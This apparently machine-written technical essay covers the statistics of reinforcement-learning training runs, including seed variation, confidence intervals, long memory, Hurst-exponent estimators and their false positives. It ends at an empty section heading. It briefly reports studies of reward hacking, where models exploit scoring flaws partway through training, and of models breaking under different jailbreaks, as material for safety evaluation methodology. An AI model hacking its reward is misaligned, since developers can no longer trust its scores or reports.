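# Long memory and heavy tails in reinforcement learning runs, and what they do to safety evaluations

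## Training runs, random seeds and the claims made from them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and gradually changes to receive more. Chance affects training at many points, so training the same agent twice can produce two agents that behave differently. This matters for AI safety because claims about an agent's behaviour often rest on a handful of training runs. The usual statistics also assume that fluctuations die out quickly and that extreme results are rare. Such claims are weaker than they look when fluctuations persist (long memory) or extreme results occur often (heavy tails).

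*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) defines the agent's task as maximising cumulative reward, so an action can be worth taking for a reward that comes many steps later. "Deep" means the agent contains a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are called weights. A typical control agent plays the Atari game Breakout, moving a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) trained such agents with deep Q-learning. The network takes in the screen and estimates how much reward will follow each possible move. The agent usually makes the move with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, and it stores what happened. Training then adjusts the weights using random samples from that store.

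Language models now learn in a similar way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason by rewarding correct final answers in a required format. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 512 rollouts, or sampled attempts at a task. The algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for its group of 16 and adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely.

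A learning curve plots a score against the training step. DeepSeek's curve on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rises from 15.6% to 77.9%, with a jump at step 8,200, when the company doubled the maximum answer length. A curve can also track a behavioural metric, a rate or score that measures how an agent acts. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models to write code in environments with loopholes and recorded at every step the share of rollouts that exploited one to get high reward through a flaw in the scoring, which is known as reward hacking. The step at which half the rollouts hacked the reward changed when the researchers repeated a run in which only chance differed.

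### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

A training run is one execution of a training procedure, from starting weights to final model. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during the run. The random choices in a run come from a routine that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. The recipe is everything that stays the same when someone repeats a run with a different seed: the starting model, the data, the algorithm and the settings. "Five seeds" means five runs of one recipe that differ only in their random choices.

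For the Breakout agent, these choices set the starting weights, the stored experiences that each update uses, the random moves and any chance events in the game. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the effect of each source of randomness separately. They first built a version with no randomness and confirmed that repeated runs ended with identical weights. They then restored one source at a time and trained five agents for each.

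| What differed between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Sampling of stored experience | 132.8 | 6.7% |
| Rounding in the graphics processor | 126.5 | 12.4% |
| Random moves during training | 126.9 | 16.9% |
| Chance events in the game | 29.0 | 37.7% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 43.6% |

The low score for chance events reflects a harder version of the game, in which the previous move repeats a quarter of the time whatever the agent chooses. The order of the rows is unreliable because five runs measure a spread only roughly. Nagarajan and colleagues could distinguish the effect of starting weights from that of rounding only at a lenient threshold, and could not distinguish it from that of random moves. The table does show that any one source of variation is enough to make the runs diverge. Nagarajan and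 colleagues attribute this to a cascade in which an agent's actions determine the experience it learns from next, so a small early difference changes the later data, which widens the difference.

Reinforcement learning runs on language models have fewer sources of chance. They usually start from an already trained model, so the starting weights are part of the recipe. Deng and colleagues also count the order of the prompts as part of the recipe, which leaves the sampling of rollouts as the main source of chance.

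Rounding can make results differ even when the seed is fixed. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traced most of the variation in language model outputs to the way servers group requests. The size of a group depends on how busy the server is, and changing the size changes the order of the additions. The company asked one model the same question 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the most probable next word, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Software that keeps the order of additions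 constant made all 1,000 texts identical, but ran more slowly.

In reinforcement learning the rollouts are the training data, so one changed word in a rollout can alter the next update. The same problem affects the earlier stage, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, repeated that stage with the original seed. The resulting models were barely more similar to the original in which harmful requests they refused than models trained with a new seed were. A seed is better understood as a label for one of the models a training recipe could produce than as a way to reproduce that model.

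### Where results vary

An agent's measured behaviour varies at four levels: the run, the checkpoint within the run, the prompt or environment, and the rollout.

Scores can vary widely between checkpoints even without any randomness. When Nagarajan and colleagues repeatedly evaluated their deterministic Breakout agent from a single starting position during training, its score swung sharply from one evaluation to the next, because small changes in the weights changed how it played. If an evaluator tests only the final checkpoint, the result therefore depends on when training happened to stop.

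Variation between prompts is easy to confuse with variation between rollouts of the same prompt, since both scatter the answers. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, separates the two using two sets of test questions on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. One set asks about simple tables and the other about the validity of logical arguments. On the tables, the models tended to get some questions consistently right and others consistently wrong. On the logical arguments, their results varied more between repeated attempts at the same question. Repeating each question many times would therefore help more with the arguments, and adding new questions would help more with the tables.

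Two clusters in pooled scores can come from variation within each trained model or from differences between models. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained Atari agents from ten seeds per game and algorithm, and played 100 games with each trained model. With one algorithm on Q\*bert, the scores of individual models formed two clusters, and the overall mean of about 2,425 fell between them, where there were few scores. On Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only in the pooled scores of the ten models. The two cases call for different remedies, and a mean with a standard error can't distinguish either from a single cluster of scores.

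### Claims about a model and claims about a recipe

The claim that a trained model misbehaves at rate *p* is about one set of weights, while the claim that a training recipe produces models that misbehave at rate *p* covers every model the recipe could have produced, including those nobody has trained. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) drew the same distinction in *The MultiBERTs*, between an "artifact" and the "procedure" that made it, and trained 25 copies of the language model BERT so that researchers could study the procedure. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, describe a checkpoint as one sample from a recipe.

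A claim about a model and a claim about its training recipe need different evidence. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports results for three seeds of one recipe for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to reason in Greek. The share of rollouts that never gave the answer line requested in the prompt ranged from 3% to 41% across the three seeds. If an evaluator has only the 3% model, three failures in 100 rollouts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 8%, while 300 failures in 10,000 narrow it to between about 2.7% and 3.3%. With 10,000 rollouts, a claim about that model is well supported, but the evaluator still has only one observation of the recipe. A claim about the recipe needs more training runs, because even ten million more rollouts from the same model would not reveal the 41% rate that another seed produced.

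Some metrics vary less between runs. In the same three runs, the models reasoned in Greek every time. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports that when a model with 32 billion weights was trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, its accuracy across three seeds had a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points or less. The share of programs that failed by exceeding time or memory limits varied more, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.3 points under two of the settings. A stable score on the main benchmark is therefore weak evidence that other behaviours are stable.

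A claim about a recipe can also concern either the average rate across runs or the share of runs that turn out unacceptable. Choi and colleagues trained a detector of false statements 59 times from one recipe and required a score of at least 0.70. Most runs scored about 0.97, and the mean of 0.884 met the requirement, but 12 of the 59 runs did not, and several of those scored near chance. Almost no run scored close to the mean. Someone about to train the detector once would want to know that about one run in five fails, which can't be seen from the mean. A few successful runs don't rule out a high failure rate either. After five runs without a failure, the recipe's failure rate could still be as high as 37%, at 90% confidence, and it takes 22 runs without a failure to bring that limit under 10%.

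Model publishers rarely provide this kind of evidence. Choi and colleagues surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models. Many listed the random seed, usually 42, but only three gave results from more than one run, and none gave a failure rate for training.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts one seed for a bounded measurement of one model, such as how fast it generates text, provided the evaluator estimates the variation within that run. It does not accept one seed as evidence that training raised accuracy by two points or that a method is stable. By this standard, one seed is enough to measure the rate of misbehaviour in a model that a company is about to release, but not to show that a training method prevents misbehaviour.

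### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate from a sample and the true value. For the mean of *n* independent observations it equals *s*/√*n*, where *s*, the standard deviation, measures how far single observations scatter around their mean, so halving the standard error takes four times as many observations.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, usually about two standard errors to each side. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. Coverage is the share that actually do. A 95% interval with 70% coverage is too narrow, but it looks normal in a single experiment. With few observations, *s* is uncertain, and the interval has to be wider to compensate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the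 distance to each side as 2.26 standard errors for ten observations and 1.96 for a large sample.

For a claim about a recipe's average rate, the standard error has two parts. With *R* runs and *m* independent rollouts from each,

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{R\,m}$$

where σ_B² is the between-run variance, meaning the variance of the true rate from run to run, and σ_W² is the average variance of single rollouts within a run. Take a recipe whose models misbehave 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. Three runs with 1,000 rollouts each give a standard error of 5.8 points. A million rollouts from each run leave it at 5.8, because only the second term shrinks. Spreading the original 3,000 rollouts over thirty runs brings it down to 2.0.

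All of this assumes that the observations are independent and that there are enough of them for their average to roughly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that gives the multiplier of 1.96.

Researchers most often violate independence by counting the wrong unit. Krishnamachari describes a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and reports *n* = 1,000,000, when the experiment has one independent unit, observed a million times. Treating 10,000 rollouts from one model as 10,000 observations of its training recipe is the same mistake. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) finds it in published fairness measurements of speech models. Their intervals reflect only the sampling of test items on a released checkpoint, which is a smaller source of uncertainty than the variation between training runs. Long memory makes observations within a run even less independent. Correlation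 between steps fades so slowly that its sum over all distances is infinite, so even widely spaced checkpoints can repeat much of the same information.

Krishnamachari gives thirty observations as a common rule of thumb for treating an average as normally distributed when the data are moderately skewed. Few studies train thirty models, and the detector runs of Choi and colleagues are more than moderately skewed, with most scores near 0.97 and a few near chance. Heavy tails, in which extreme values become rarer only slowly as they grow, make normality a less reliable assumption because one extreme run can dominate an average. The distribution of the average then approaches normal very slowly or, if the variance is infinite, never.

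## Long memory: definition, measurement and false signs of it

A metric recorded at every training step forms a time series, in which neighbouring values are usually similar. The autocorrelation at lag *k*, written ρ(*k*), is the correlation between values *k* steps apart. It is near 1 when those values are nearly always high or low together, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The definition assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and autocorrelations do not change over time.

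In a short-memory series the autocorrelations shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The usual example is the first-order autoregressive series, or AR(1), in which each value is a fixed fraction φ of the previous one plus fresh noise. Its autocorrelation is φ^*k*, an exponential decay. In a long-memory series the sum is infinite because the decay follows a power law:

$$\rho(k) \approx H(2H-1)\,k^{2H-2}, \qquad 0.5 < H < 1$$

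Fractional Gaussian noise, the standard model of long memory, has this form, and *H* is the Hurst exponent. The difference shows only at long lags. The correlation between neighbouring values is 0.90 in an AR(1) series with φ = 0.9 and 0.74 in fractional Gaussian noise with *H* = 0.9. At lag 10 the correlations are 0.35 and 0.45, and at lag 100 they are 0.00003 and 0.29.

Most standard models of sequences have short memory. *A Statistical Investigation of Long Memory in Language and Music* (Greaves-Tunnell and Harchaoui, 2019) proves this for several families, including any quantity computed from a Markov process with finitely many states, where the next state depends only on the present one. A training run with fixed settings arguably fits that description, since a computer can store only finitely many values of the weights. Its memory could then be long only in a practical sense, with power-law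 decay over lags comparable to the length of the run.

*A brief history of long memory* (Graves, Gramacy and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to dam building, and to Harold Hurst, who studied the Nile for the Egyptian government. A reservoir that evens out a river's flow over *n* years must hold the range of the accumulated surpluses and deficits. If yearly flows were independent, this range, divided by the standard deviation of the flows, would grow as *n*^0.5. In 1951 Hurst examined 690 series, from river levels to tree rings and sunspots, and found an average exponent of 0.72. Dams designed on the assumption of independence could therefore be too low. Hurst's fitting method was dubious because it forced every line through a fixed starting point, but the excess over 0.5 still needed explaining. In the 1960s Benoit Mandelbrot explained it with fractional Gaussian noise, and was the first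 to distinguish long memory from heavy tails. Other hydrologists suspected that the average flow had simply changed over the years, and the same doubt applies to any estimate from a training run.

### What long memory costs

The variance of a sum of *n* values, each with variance σ², has one part from the values themselves and one from every pair of them:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S_n) = n\sigma^2 + 2\sigma^2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-k)\,\rho(k)$$

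With short memory both parts grow in proportion to *n*. For a long AR(1) series the total is close to *n*σ²(1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is 19 times the independent value when φ = 0.9. With long memory the second part grows faster than *n* and takes over. Putting in the power law and replacing the sum by an integral gives

$$2\sigma^2\int_0^n (n-k)\,H(2H-1)\,k^{2H-2}\,dk = \sigma^2 n^{2H}$$

For fractional Gaussian noise this is the exact total. Koutsoyiannis (2003), in *Climate change, the Hurst phenomenon, and hydrological statistics*, derives it from the model's defining property, which is that the deviation of a sum of *n* values from its mean has the same distribution as *n*^*H* times the deviation of a single value. If a single value has variance σ², the sum has variance σ²*n*^(2*H*), and dividing that by *n*² gives the variance of the mean, σ²*n*^(2*H*−2). The mean of *N* independent values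 would have variance σ²/*N*, so the effective sample size is *n*^(2−2*H*).

| Series | Effective size of 1,000 points | Effective size of 100,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| AR(1), φ = 0.9 | 53 | 5,263 |
| Long memory, *H* = 0.75 | 32 | 316 |
| Long memory, *H* = 0.9 | 4 | 10 |

Under short memory, collecting 100 times as much data cuts the variance of the sample mean by a factor of 100, however strongly neighbouring points are correlated. With *H* = 0.9, it cuts the variance by a factor of only about 2.5, and halving the standard error takes 1,024 times as many points instead of four times as many.

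The usual formula for the standard error of the mean, *s*/√*n*, gives too small a value for a series with long memory. The divisor √*n* is too large, and *s* tends to be too small because a slowly drifting series stays closer to its own average than to the true mean. By Koutsoyiannis's correction, the sample variance of 1,000 points with *H* = 0.9 is about 25% too low on average. Together, the two errors make the reported standard error about 18 times too small.

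Weighting some observations more heavily barely improves the average, because the plain mean is already very close to the best weighted one, as Koutsoyiannis notes. Moldavskaya (2026), in *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization for Machine Learning under Long-Range Dependence*, proves a related result for models fitted to long-memory data. Weights that rise or fall as a power of time, within a certain range, change the error by a constant factor but not the exponent that sets how fast it shrinks. In the paper's simulations, the best weights helped only modestly.

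### Three ways to estimate *H*

Rescaled range analysis follows Hurst's reservoir calculation. Weron's *Estimating long range dependence* describes the modern version. The analyst cuts the series into blocks of equal length, subtracts each block's mean, and computes a running total of the deviations. The rescaled range is the difference between the highest and lowest values of that total, divided by the block's standard deviation. The analyst averages it over the blocks, repeats the calculation for other block lengths, and plots the logarithm of the average against the logarithm of the length. The slope of a straight line fitted to the points estimates *H*.

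The slope is well above 0.5 for short blocks of independent noise, so the plain method can indicate memory where there is none. A common correction subtracts the values expected from independent noise. Andrew Lo's modified version is meant to correct for short memory by adding autocorrelations at short lags to the standard deviation. Kristoufek (2012), in *How are rescaled range analyses affected by different memory and distributional properties?*, tested Lo's version on simulated series with a true *H* of 0.75. The estimates were about 0.10 too low with 512 points and about 0.15 too low with 16,384, because the correction removed long memory along with short. Kristoufek also drew the noise from eight distributions, some with very heavy tails. This had little effect on the plain method's estimates, except that extreme skewness combined with extreme outliers lowered them. Heavy tails alone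 are therefore unlikely to produce false long memory with the plain method.

Detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) also uses a running total, but measures its scatter around a fitted curve. Kantelhardt, Koscielny-Bunde and colleagues, in *Detecting Long-range Correlations with Detrended Fluctuation Analysis*, describe four steps:

1. Subtract the mean of the whole series and form the running total, which they call the profile.
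2. Cut the profile into segments of length *s*.
3. Fit a polynomial to each segment by least squares and subtract it.
4. Average the squared remainders over all segments and take the square root, *F*(*s*).

Repeating steps 2 to 4 for different *s* gives a plot of log *F*(*s*) against log *s*, whose slope is again *H*. The polynomial is a straight line in DFA1 and a quadratic in DFA2. On short segments *F*(*s*) deviates from the power law, which raises the estimate of *H*. Kantelhardt and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the series to destroy its correlations, then dividing *F*(*s*) by the deviation that remains.

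The third method, log-periodogram regression, uses the periodogram, which splits the variance of a series among oscillations of different frequencies. As the frequency λ approaches zero, the periodogram levels off under short memory but keeps rising in proportion to λ^(−2*d*) under long memory, where *d* = *H* − 0.5. The regression fits a straight line to the logarithm of the periodogram against log λ, using only the *m* lowest frequencies, usually about √*n* of them. The slope estimates −2*d*.

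Unlike the other two methods, this one has a known standard error for long series, π/√(24*m*), where *m* is the number of frequencies used. For 1,000 points and 31 frequencies, the standard error is 0.115. An evaluator with 50 checkpoints has only seven frequencies and a standard error of 0.24, so the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.75 contains every value from 0.5 to 1. The local Whittle estimator fits the same power law by approximate maximum likelihood and is somewhat more precise, with a standard error of 1/(2√*m*), or 0.09 for 1,000 points.

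Strong short memory biases the regression when it includes frequencies beyond the flat part of the spectrum. For 1,000 points of the AR(1) series with φ = 0.9, whose true *H* is 0.5, the theoretical spectrum implies an average estimate of about 0.75. Using only ten frequencies lowers this average to 0.56 but raises the standard error to 0.20.

Simulations show how inaccurate each method is on short series. Weron applied all three to 10,000 series of independent noise at each length, using the corrected form of the rescaled range. *A comparison of Hurst exponent estimators in long-range dependent curve time series* (2020) reports the average error on long-memory series of 250 observations, where each observation is a curve instead of a single number.

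| Method | Standard deviation of estimates, 256 points | Same, 1,024 points | Average error at 250, true *H* = 0.55 | Average error at 250, true *H* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled range | 0.17 | 0.07 | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| DFA | 0.10 | 0.06 | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Log-periodogram | 0.22 | 0.14 | +0.02 | +0.04 |

For true values between 0.55 and 0.90, rescaled range analysis gives average estimates between about 0.62 and 0.74, so it barely separates weak memory from strong on a series this short. The log-periodogram has the smallest average error, but its estimates vary the most. DFA gives the steadiest estimates of the three on independent noise, but it tends to show false signs of long memory on weakly dependent series.

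### What imitates long memory

All three methods detect slow movement, which can have causes other than long memory. In a learning curve, one cause is training itself, which is meant to change the average score. The curve isn't stationary, so strictly it has no Hurst exponent, but any of the methods will still return a number for it.

In *The Hurst effect under trends*, Bhattacharya, Gupta and Waymire (1983) calculated the exponent that the rescaled range gives when a trend of the form *c*(*m* + *n*)^β is added to a short-memory series, where *n* is time and *m* shifts the starting point. As the series grows, the exponent approaches 1 + β if β is between −0.5 and 0, and 1 if β is positive. It approaches the correct value of 0.5 only if β = 0 or β ≤ −0.5. The size of the trend, *c*, doesn't affect the limit unless it is zero. If an agent's score approaches its plateau with the remaining gap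 shrinking as *n*^(−0.3), the estimate tends to 0.7 even when the fluctuations around the curve are independent.

Sudden changes in a series can also produce false signs of long memory. The review *Fractional integration and cointegration* (2022) traces this warning to the hydrologist Vít Klemeš, who argued in 1974 that a changing mean could produce Hurst's result. Diebold and Inoue (1999), in *Long Memory and Structural Change*, developed a theory of the effect and measured it. One of their simulations used independent noise around a mean that switches between 0 and 1. This series has short memory because the chance of a switch is the same at every step. They generated 10,000 series for each setting and used log-periodogram regression to test, at the 5% level, whether *d* was 0.

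The test wrongly found long memory in 98% of 1,000-point series that had a 1% chance of switching at each step. When the chance was 5%, it did so in 38% of 1,000-point series and 17% of 4,000-point series. A few switches look like slow drift, but frequent switches average out as the series gets longer. The test was also slightly miscalibrated, but by far too little to explain the 98% rate. In another simulation, it gave false alarms in about 10% of 1,000-point series that had almost no lasting shifts.

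Training runs have changes of both kinds. DeepSeek caused a level shift when it doubled the maximum answer length and the learning curve jumped. A model that begins to hack its reward partway through a run moves into a new regime without anyone changing the settings. One such change can be enough for a test to detect long memory. When Diebold and Inoue gave each step a 0.1% chance of a lasting shift, so that a series of 1,000 points had one shift on average, the test detected long memory in 52% of the series.

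The sum of many short-memory series can also look like long memory, and in the limit it can have true long memory. Diebold and Inoue recount a 1980 result by the economist Clive Granger about the sum of a very large number of AR(1) series. If their coefficients φ spread all the way up towards 1, the sum's autocorrelation can decay as a power law even though each series' autocorrelation decays exponentially. With finitely many series, the power law holds only up to the memory length of the slowest one. A benchmark score is an average over many prompts, and if performance on some prompts fluctuates over tens of steps and on others over thousands, the average could follow a power law for the length of a run. The effective sample size over that run would be as small as under true long memory, so mistaking this pattern for long memory would mislead less than the other false signs.

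### Checking an estimate

The most direct check is to remove the trend and estimate again, but the method has to suit the trend. DFA1 doesn't remove a straight-line trend, because DFA first adds up the series, which turns the line into a parabola. Removing it takes DFA2, and in general each order of DFA removes trends one degree lower than its own. In *Comparison of detrending methods for fluctuation analysis* (2008), a linear rise of ten standard deviations in a series with a true exponent of 0.65 made the DFA1 plot steeper for segments longer than about 190 points. In *Effect of Trends on Detrended Fluctuation Analysis*, Hu, Ivanov and colleagues found similar bends from periodic and power-law trends. If the slope falls at a higher order of DFA, a trend caused part of it. However, polynomial detrending of any order can't remove a sudden jump.

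Differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one, turns a straight-line trend into a constant. It also lowers *d* by 1, so a series with *d* = 0.3 becomes one with *d* = −0.7, outside the range of −0.5 to 0.5 for which the standard theory of the spectral estimators holds. Differencing therefore works better for a metric that wanders like a random walk (*d* = 1) than for one that fluctuates around a smooth curve.

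Another way is to compare several runs of the same recipe. Subtracting one run's curve from another's at each step removes any trend that the recipe gives both, whatever its shape. But a jump that occurs at different steps in the two runs remains in the difference as a temporary shift.

Removing trends can also destroy evidence of long memory. Long-memory series drift in one direction for long stretches with no outside cause, and Koutsoyiannis points out that subtracting trends identified by eye from such a series lowers *H* to about 0.5. The flow of one Greek river in that study fell over 78 of 91 years, and the estimate of *H* with the fall left in was 0.79. Removing the fall means treating it as a trend rather than a product of memory, which is the very question the analysis is meant to settle.

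Automatic searches for jumps have the same weakness. A common criterion accepts a new break if it improves the fit by more than a penalty. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) shows that under long memory, the improvement from a false break grows as *n*^(2*d*), while the penalty grows only as log *n*. The criterion will therefore accept breaks that aren't there if the series is long enough. The paper's remedy is to estimate breaks and memory together, alternating between them. For a training run, developers can often also compare suspected breaks with the times they changed the settings.

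Splitting the series is a simple test for a single jump. If one shift produced the high estimate, the parts before and after it should each give about 0.5, while long memory should give similar high values in both. The estimates are less precise because each part has fewer points. For two halves of 500 points, the difference between log-periodogram estimates has a standard error of about 0.19, so only a large difference is informative. Averaging is a similar test for short memory. *Fractal and Multifractal Time Series* (2008) suggests repeating the analysis on two-year averages if daily data might have correlations lasting up to two years. Such averaging removes most short memory but preserves long memory, though few training runs are long enough to leave many points afterwards.

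The most direct way to test an estimate of long memory is to compare it with estimates from simulated series that have none. The analyst fits a model with a trend and short memory, generates thousands of series of the same length from it, and applies the same estimator to each. If the real estimate falls well inside the simulated range, the data give no reason to prefer long memory. The model has to include the trend and any level shifts from the start, because ignoring a level shift pushes the estimated φ towards 1. *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification* (2021) attributes this result to earlier work by Pierre Perron.

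Simulation also replaces rules of thumb that are much too lenient. One takes 1/√*n* as the standard deviation of a rescaled-range estimate, which gives 0.03 for 1,024 points, but Weron's simulations gave 0.07. A straight line on a logarithmic plot is also weak evidence of long memory. Maraun, Rust and Timmer (2004), in *Tempting long-memory*, compared a long-memory model with a short-memory one and concluded that DFA on a finite series can't single out long memory. They advise checking whether the slope stays constant across different ranges of segment lengths. According to *Detecting long-range dependence for time-varying linear models* (2021), some formal tests take true long memory as the null hypothesis. Others take a false appearance of long memory as the null, and these usually have to assume a particular form of change in the series.

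Diebold and Inoue argue that when switches are rare, "structural change" and "long memory" are in effect two names for one phenomenon, and that long memory may be a convenient description for forecasting even if it is false. Their argument is reasonable for a run of fixed length. The AR(1) series for which log-periodogram regression wrongly gives *H* = 0.75 has an effective sample size of 53 at 1,000 steps, and the false diagnosis gives 32, so an evaluator who relied on it would report an interval that was somewhat too wide. The error matters more when someone is deciding whether to collect more data, because it grows with the length of the run. At 100,000 steps the true figure is about 5,300, and the false diagnosis gives 316.

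## Evidence on memory in training curves

No one seems to have published an estimate of the Hurst exponent for a reinforcement learning agent's returns (the total reward it collects per attempt) or for any behavioural metric during training. Researchers have instead looked for memory in the noise of the weight updates, the movement of the weights and the data an agent learns from. None of this work establishes long memory in reinforcement learning, and some of the results are evidence against it.

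### Noise in the updates

Training uses the gradient to change the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Calculating the gradient on all the training data takes a lot of computation, so each step uses a small random batch. Gradient noise is the difference between the batch's gradient and the full one, and most theorists treat it as independent from step to step.

Tan, Zhang and Liu (2021), in *Understanding Short-Range Memory Effects in Deep Neural Networks*, modelled the noise with fractional Brownian motion instead, which is the running total of fractional Gaussian noise. They trained image and text classifiers, with three seeds per model, and used rescaled range analysis to estimate *H*. The estimates were "far away from 0.5". They fell as batch size increased and rose with the learning rate.

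Tan and colleagues use "short-range memory" in their title to mean *H* below 0.5, which is not the usual sense of short memory. Lucchi, Orvieto and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Theoretical Properties of Noise Correlation in Stochastic Optimization* that successive steps are then negatively correlated, so a fall tends to follow a rise. Averages of such noise settle faster than averages of independent noise, whereas long memory makes averages settle more slowly.

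The case for fractional Brownian motion has several gaps. Tan and colleagues rely on a convergence theorem that requires *H* to be at least 0.5, which doesn't fit the effect they named. It is also unclear whether their series follow the noise over training steps or across the weights at a single step, and only correlation over training steps would be memory. They reject a heavy-tailed model of the noise because independent heavy-tailed draws give an *H* of 0.5 in simulations. That rules out independent heavy-tailed noise, but correlated heavy-tailed noise could still produce the estimates they report.

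Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found a simpler source of negative correlation. Supervised training usually proceeds in epochs, each of which uses every example exactly once. If the weights barely change during an epoch of *M* batches, the batch gradients average to the full gradient, so the noise sums to zero. A batch that pushes too far one way leaves examples that push the other way. Any two batches in an epoch therefore have a correlation of −1/(*M* − 1). Two batches *h* steps apart fall in the same epoch with probability (*M* − *h*)/*M*, which gives

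$$\rho(h) = -\frac{M-h}{M(M-1)}, \qquad 1 \le h \le M$$

and zero at longer lags. These correlations sum to −1/2. In the formula for the variance of a sum, that is just enough to cancel the part that grows with *n*. For *M* = 1,000, the variance of the summed noise levels off at about 334 times that of a single step, while independent noise would reach 20,000 times after 20 epochs.

Kühn and Rosenow checked the formula on a small image classifier with about 137,000 weights. After 100 epochs of training, they recorded the noise at each of the next 20,000 steps. The predicted correlations are only about −0.001, so they averaged over 5,000 directions in weight space. The result matched the formula closely.

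This mechanism could explain an *H* below 0.5 in the earlier study if those series ran over training steps. It would also fit the lower estimates for larger batches, since larger batches mean fewer steps per epoch, but it would not explain the effect of the learning rate. It may matter less in reinforcement learning, where the agent keeps generating new data and the noise need not cancel over an epoch.

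### Movement of the weights

If updates were independent, the weights would move away from their starting point like a random walk, with the distance growing as *t*^0.5. Updates that persist in one direction give a larger exponent, and updates that cancel give a smaller one. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) reviews two earlier findings about this distance. In 2017 Elad Hoffer and colleagues reported that it grew only as the logarithm of the number of steps. In 2021 Guozhang Chen and colleagues found that the weights moved faster than a random walk early in training and slower later. Hennick and De Baerdemacker saw the same sequence in their own small networks. They attribute the slow phase to the shape of the error surface, which they compare to a porous material that traps whatever diffuses through it.

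They also fitted exponents to models late in training. Three small language models gave 0.32, 0.33 and 0.49, and three image classifiers gave 0.004 or less. A power law fitted every model well, but the exponents imply very different behaviour. An exponent of 0.49 is almost that of a random walk, 0.5, while at 0.004 the distance grows by only about 3% when time increases a thousandfold. The image classifiers were at a low learning rate by then and may hardly have been moving. The fast early phase doesn't require memory either, because training pushes the weights steadily towards lower error, and a constant push alone gives an exponent of 1.

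Kühn and Rosenow's results suggest that weights can have a long but finite memory. They predict correlations lasting six or seven epochs, more than 6,000 steps in their experiment, in directions where moving the weights hardly affects the error. To measure these correlations, they first had to subtract a steady drift, which continued after the error had levelled off. They warn that the drift changes speed over longer periods, so a longer recording would again require separating trend from memory.

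### The data an agent learns from

Reinforcement learning adds a source of dependence that supervised training lacks, because successive observations come from one continuous stretch of experience. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) measures this dependence for deep Q-learning, the method behind the Breakout agent, on three standard test problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole (FrozenLake) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander).

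Their measure, the τ-mixing coefficient, is how much knowing the past changes the probabilities of what happens *k* steps later. It measures this change as a Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the coefficient decays exponentially, the autocorrelations of any bounded quantity have a finite sum, which rules out long memory.

The true coefficient depends on the entire past, so Halgryn and colleagues estimated a simpler version. For each state-action pair in a sequence, they found the 20 most similar pairs, collected what came *k* steps after each, and compared this with the overall distribution. They took the largest difference and subtracted the value they got from shuffled data. They applied this method to whole attempts by a trained agent and to the batches of 128 stored experiences used in its training.

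In the whole attempts, dependence faded quickly and roughly exponentially on FrozenLake and LunarLander, but much more slowly on CartPole. The CartPole decay could still be exponential with a long time constant, since the estimates covered fewer than 500 lags. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that rewards can also stay correlated for a long time within an attempt when the agent can't observe the full state of its environment. Within the training batches, the decay was approximately exponential on all three problems.

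Long memory greatly reduces the effective sample size. Under exponential decay, Halgryn and colleagues put it at about *n*/log *n*, up to a constant factor. For 100,000 observations that is around 8,700, compared with 10 under long memory with *H* = 0.9.

However, the experiment used one training run per problem and a sampling method designed to preserve the order of the data, whereas deep Q-learning normally samples at random with replacement. It also measured lags in moves by an agent that had stopped learning or in positions within one batch, not in training steps. The results are evidence against long memory in the data that enter an update, but they do not show whether an agent's behaviour at step 1,000 still affects its behaviour at step 100,000.

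### Returns over time and across runs

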